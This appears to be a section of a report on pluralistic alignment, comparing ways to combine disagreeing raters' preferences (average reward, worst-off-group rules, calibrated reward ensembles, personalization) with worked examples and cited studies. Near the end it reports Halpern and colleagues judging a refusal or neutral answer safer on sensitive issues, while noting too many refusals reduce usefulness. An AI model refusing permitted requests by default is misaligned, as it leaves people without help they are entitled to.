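Shirali and colleagues argue that if one model has to serve everyone, it should maximize the average reward across rater types. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of its votes. They argue that it therefore shouldn't change the developer's decision either. They prove that only weighted sums of the groups' scores meet this condition, and weighting everybody equally gives the average.

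Maximizing the score of the worst-off group fails the test. Suppose the majority gives A 1 point and B 0, while the minority gives A 0 and B 6. Adding 10 to both of the minority's scores, or subtracting 10 from both, doesn't change anyone's vote. But if we add 10, the majority has the lower score under either option, so the rule picks A. If we subtract 10, the minority has the lower score under either option, so the rule picks B.

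Learning the average requires some information about who cast which vote, but a little is enough for an approximation. DPO applies the logistic formula to one shared score gap, although the votes come from people with different gaps, and the error grows with the variance of those gaps. Shirali and colleagues correct for this by estimating the variance from linked pairs of votes by the same person. The estimate relies on how much people's chances of choosing A vary. With forced choices, the variance of those chances is a quarter of the persistent disagreement that repeated questions measure, so a developer who has already asked raters twice can reuse those answers.

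The problem remains for direct methods such as DPO even if every rater type votes on every comparison. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that leads to the best single model, given enough data, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Unanimous votes contain the right information because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that every type picks A rather than B depend on the gap between the scores of A and B, summed over types.

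We can see how much data this discards by treating the hundred students as five equal types, four that prefer A by 1 point and one that prefers B by 6. The gaps add up to 2 points in favor of B, so unanimous votes go to B about 7.4 times as often as to A, in line with the average. But the five types agree on only about 0.6% of the occasions when they vote, and the loss discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every direct loss that reliably finds the best model has to discard the comparisons with disagreement. Unlike trimming, this removes the whole comparison and not just the dissenters' votes. The guarantee requires every type to vote, so it doesn't cover keeping the items on which a few random raters happen to agree, which did worst in the toxicity experiment described earlier.

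The practical alternative is to train one reward model per rater type, average their scores, and relabel the comparisons with the average before training the language model. This uses all the votes, but the developer has to identify the types and train and store several reward models.

The evidence for these methods comes from simulated raters. Shirali and colleagues relabeled the HH data as if three types of users preferred long, short and medium-length text. With one anonymous vote per comparison, a reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test cases, and a model trained with DPO agreed on 67.4%. Unanimous labels raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%, but they also required many more votes, because the researchers drew votes for each comparison until all three types agreed.

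The average also has a weakness, because the Bradley–Terry model measures the strength of a preference by its consistency. A rater who prefers B by 6 points chooses it about 400 times for every time they choose A, while a rater who prefers it by 1 point chooses it only 2.7 times as often as A. Someone who always picks the shorter answer therefore seems to care a great deal about length, even if the choice hardly matters to them. The developer can ask raters how much a choice matters to them, but they may exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing a rule is a social and political decision, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

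A developer without rater identifiers can still look for disputed answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output instead of one number, and prefer outputs whose low-end scores are good. They tested this on HH, a dataset of real raters' judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The cautious version did so 13.4% of the time and was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2%, compared with 68.2%). In the case of the ageing parent, where both recommendations have opponents, this method would favor an answer that neither side strongly dislikes.

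### Answers that cover, adopt or sample views

The three kinds of pluralism introduced at the start of the report come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Each uses the twenty votes differently.

An Overton-pluralistic answer presents every reasonable view. To build one, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers and dropping the unreasonable groups, for instance by requiring a minimum level of support. That minimum can trim minority views again, since a 25% threshold would remove B from the answer. If the threshold is too low, the model may present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one.

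The best evidence on such answers comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control, from 7,434 people in the United States. The prompts came from Reddit posts. For each prompt, they gathered the default answers of five models and had one of the models write three more, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side's view a short paragraph. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated one answer about it, without knowing how it was produced.

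The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Approval of balanced answers was also less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the participant's own side. People who disagree about a policy can therefore agree on what a good answer looks like. But the researchers chose the issues on which opinion is most divided, and each had two sides. The study doesn't show how the eighty would react if a view held by twenty got half the space, or whether people would accept balance when they want a recommendation.

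A steerably pluralistic model adopts a view that the user specifies, but a change in its answers isn't enough to show that the steering works. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the model's answers with the group's real answers, before and after steering. Suppose a model recommends the family home 20% of the time by default and 100% of the time when told that the user belongs to a certain community. If 60% of the community favors the family home, the model was 40 points too low before steering and is 40 points too high afterwards, because it now stereotypes the community as unanimous.

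Demographic labels are especially likely to cause this problem. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, the source of the toxicity experiment, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also trained separate models on ratings from different groups of 1,095 real participants. Models trained on the ratings of liberal, White and female participants improved by 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points more than those trained on the ratings of conservative, Black and male participants. But agreement on toxicity within each group, corrected for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44 out of 1, so a model trained on one group's ratings still averages over a lot of disagreement.

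A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does, which suits simulated surveys better than advice. If 80% of users prefer the care home and 20% prefer the family home, a model that recommends each at random in those proportions gives 68% of users the recommendation they prefer. A model that always recommends the care home does so for 80%. Sorensen and colleagues add that a distributionally pluralistic model would express a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless the developer restricts the answers to reasonable ones.

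An overall measure of fit can also miss a minority. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70–20–10 over three answers and a model that splits 70–30–0. The model misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. They also show that a model can match the whole population perfectly while reversing the preferences of two groups of equal size, because the errors cancel. The developer should therefore check the fit separately for each contested answer and each rater type.

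Kim and colleagues build proportionality into training. With two answers, their method reproduces the 80–20 split exactly. With more answers, pairwise votes don't determine how many people rank each one first, so the method takes the largest first-place share consistent with the votes for each answer and scales these shares to add up to 100%. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In the most proportional setting, every film's chance of being recommended was at least 49% of its share of first places, on average over the runs, and the recommendations beat a random film 60% of the time. Standard RLHF beat a random film 78% of the time but never recommended some people's favorites.

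### Protecting the worst-off group

Another option is to train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Unlike DRO, which gives more weight to any badly fitted vote, this method requires knowing who belongs to which group. It must also account for the arbitrary zero in each group's scores.

One solution is to compare each group's result with the best result that group could get. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) does this for every named group. It also describes a method by Latham and Moharrami that maximizes the whole population's welfare but sets a minimum for protected groups.

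In the Pell Grant example, the eighty lose 1 point whenever the model gives answer B, and the twenty lose 6 points whenever it gives A. The larger of the two groups' average losses is smallest when the model gives A one time in seven and B six times in seven. Group size doesn't affect this result, so it would be the same if two students needed the grant instead of twenty. This is intended, but it makes the definition of a group very important. If the twenty lost only 1 point from A, the model would give each answer half the time.

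Equal weighting has a similar problem. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if no one's opinion changes. If the model gives equal weight to "care home" and "family home", each gets half. If the developer splits the second into "family home for religious reasons" and "family home to save money", the family home gets two thirds.

Developers can wait to choose a rule until people have compared how different models behave. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a method that trains a small set of models. For each of many rules between favoring the plain average and favoring the worst-off group, at least one model in the set is close to the best.

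### Pairwise calibration and "outlier-free" ensembles

Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the disagreement in a weighted collection of reward models, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs A and B, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of raters who prefer A. The 80–20 vote needs only two reward models, one with weight 0.8 that prefers A and one with weight 0.2 that prefers B. The developer then trains a language model on each reward model. The system can show every language model's answer, pick the one that suits the user, or choose one at random according to the weights.

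This approach requires several votes per comparison but no rater identifiers or groups. A small ensemble is enough. If we draw k raters at random and use one reward model for each, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models keep it at or below 0.01.

Without rater identifiers, however, the models in the ensemble may not match the views of real raters. Suppose the same 20% of raters dissent on both of two questions. An ensemble in which one reward model predicts the dissenting preference only on the first question and another only on the second, each with weight 0.2, is perfectly calibrated. But none of its models reproduces the dissenters' combination of views.

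Halpern and colleagues also prove that the ensemble can be "outlier-free". The outliers here are reward models, not raters. The researchers give each reward model a disagreement score, the chance that it disagrees with a randomly chosen rater on a random comparison. A model is an outlier if its score is more than β times the lowest possible score, plus an allowance that grows with the ensemble's calibration error ε:

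disagreement score > β × lowest possible score + (β + 1)√ε

By the theorem, for any β of at least 2, the developer can remove all the outliers and still have an ensemble with a calibration error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

This can bring trimming back. Suppose that all raters vote consistently, that they split 80–20 on contested items, and that the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. On those items, the majority's reward model disagrees with a random rater 20% of the time and the minority's does so 80% of the time. That is four times as often, so with β = 3 the minority's model is an outlier. Removing it changes the ensemble's prediction from 80–20 to 100–0. The resulting error is at most 0.04, well below the 0.25 that the theorem allows, so the ensemble still counts as nearly calibrated. With β = 6, groups larger than about 14% would not be trimmed.

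In practice the danger is smaller, because real ensembles are not perfectly calibrated. Even with an error of 0.01, the allowance for β = 3 is 0.4, and the minority's model can't exceed the limit. The theorem also doesn't require a developer to remove outliers, only allows it. But the criterion is distance from the rest of the population, so it can't distinguish a cruel preference from an unusual one.

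Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets, three with human raters and one with scores from other models. Two to four reward models were usually enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at about six. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict an 80–20 vote. The real advantage comes from training a separate language model on each reward model, but they didn't test that step with users.

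### Personalization

Personalization avoids compromise by giving each user the answer that suits them. In the Pell Grant example, it has the highest average benefit of any rule.

| Rule | What the model does | Average benefit | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes, no penalty | Always gives A | 0.8 | Number of supporters |
| Average reward | Always gives B | 1.2 | Number of supporters and strength |
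| Matching the population | A 80%, B 20% | 0.88 | Number of supporters |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | A 14%, B 86% | 1.14 | Strength, whatever the group's size |
| Personalization | A for the eighty, B for the twenty | 2.0 | Each user's own preference |

The figure of 2.0 assumes that the system always knows what the user prefers. Most of the evidence that systems can learn this comes from simulations. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested PA-RLHF, which sorts raters into clusters and trains a separate reward model for each. They simulated 971 comparisons by 60 raters, of whom a third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. Overall accuracy at predicting choices rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served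 groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

We can learn little about minorities from these results. The researchers call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each group had twenty raters. The single reward model was also less accurate than a coin toss, so it was easy to improve on. The researchers didn't train a language model with the new scores.

Larger benchmarks also use substitutes for live users' judgments. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalized reward models on three widely used datasets, two with constructed preferences and one with simulated users. *UXBench Pro* (2026) uses a trained reward model to judge answers. When given the user's profile, this model preferred the personalized answer in only 45.2% of comparisons. It did so in 62.8% of comparisons for users who express themselves a lot, but in 39.5% for silent users, who leave little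 information to personalize from. A minority whose members say little to the system may therefore gain nothing from personalization, even if their votes are in the training data.

A single shared model can also be the better choice. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because extreme personalization can reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

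### Objections and replies

Protecting small groups gives people a reason to pose as one. Pooled votes can also be manipulated, since the Borda count can reward raters who misreport their preferences, but raters can gain more under some of the alternatives. Under the worst-off rule, two impostors with a recognized group label can have as much influence as eighty honest raters. Under average reward, a rater can gain influence by voting with perfect consistency.

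Kim and colleagues' method limits what such a group can gain. A group that makes up 20% of the raters can't raise the probability of its favorite answer above 60% by misreporting, or above 20% if there are only two answers. In the film experiment, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favorite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, and by less than 0.1 points under one setting of their method. But the limit depends on the group's share of the rater pool, so a campaign can raise it by adding accounts. To prevent that, the developer needs an outside estimate of the group's size, for example from a random sample. Campaigns have the least to gain from targeting Overton-pluralistic answers, because additional supporters add little once an answer presents a view, though a campaign could still lift a fringe view over the threshold for inclusion.

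Another objection is that some preferences shouldn't be served at all, and none of these rules screens them out. If twenty raters strongly want insults against an ethnic minority and the other eighty only mildly object, average reward picks the insults. The developer therefore has to apply the earlier conditions for a legitimate preference before combining preferences. Sorensen and colleagues likewise expect developers to rule out some of the views a model can adopt. Halpern and colleagues consider a neutral answer or a refusal safer than reflecting the population on the most sensitive issues. They add that too many refusals make a model less useful and that seemingly neutral answers can still frame an issue in a biased way.

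Very small groups also provide too little data for their own reward model. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which combines a small group's votes with everyone else's. Suppose a group has cast ten votes, seven of them for B, and B's share in the whole pool is 20%. If the developer adds the equivalent of twenty votes at the pool's rate, the estimate for the group is 11 out of 30, or 37%. If the group had cast 100 votes, 70 of them for B, the estimate would be 62%. Partial pooling protects against slips, but it pulls the smallest groups furthest towards the majority, so the developer should disclose how strong the pull is. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* pools the votes of people with similar preferences, which avoids some of that pull if similar people exist.

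Some methods need less data. Interviews with a few verified members of a group can establish that a view exists, what its reasons are and that it is reasonable, which is what the developer needs to know to present it in an answer. A steerable model can take the view from the user, but the developer should still ask members of the group whether the answers represent them well. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which the group agrees with everyone else. If the model's answers for the group are distinctive on those questions too, they show differences that don't exist.
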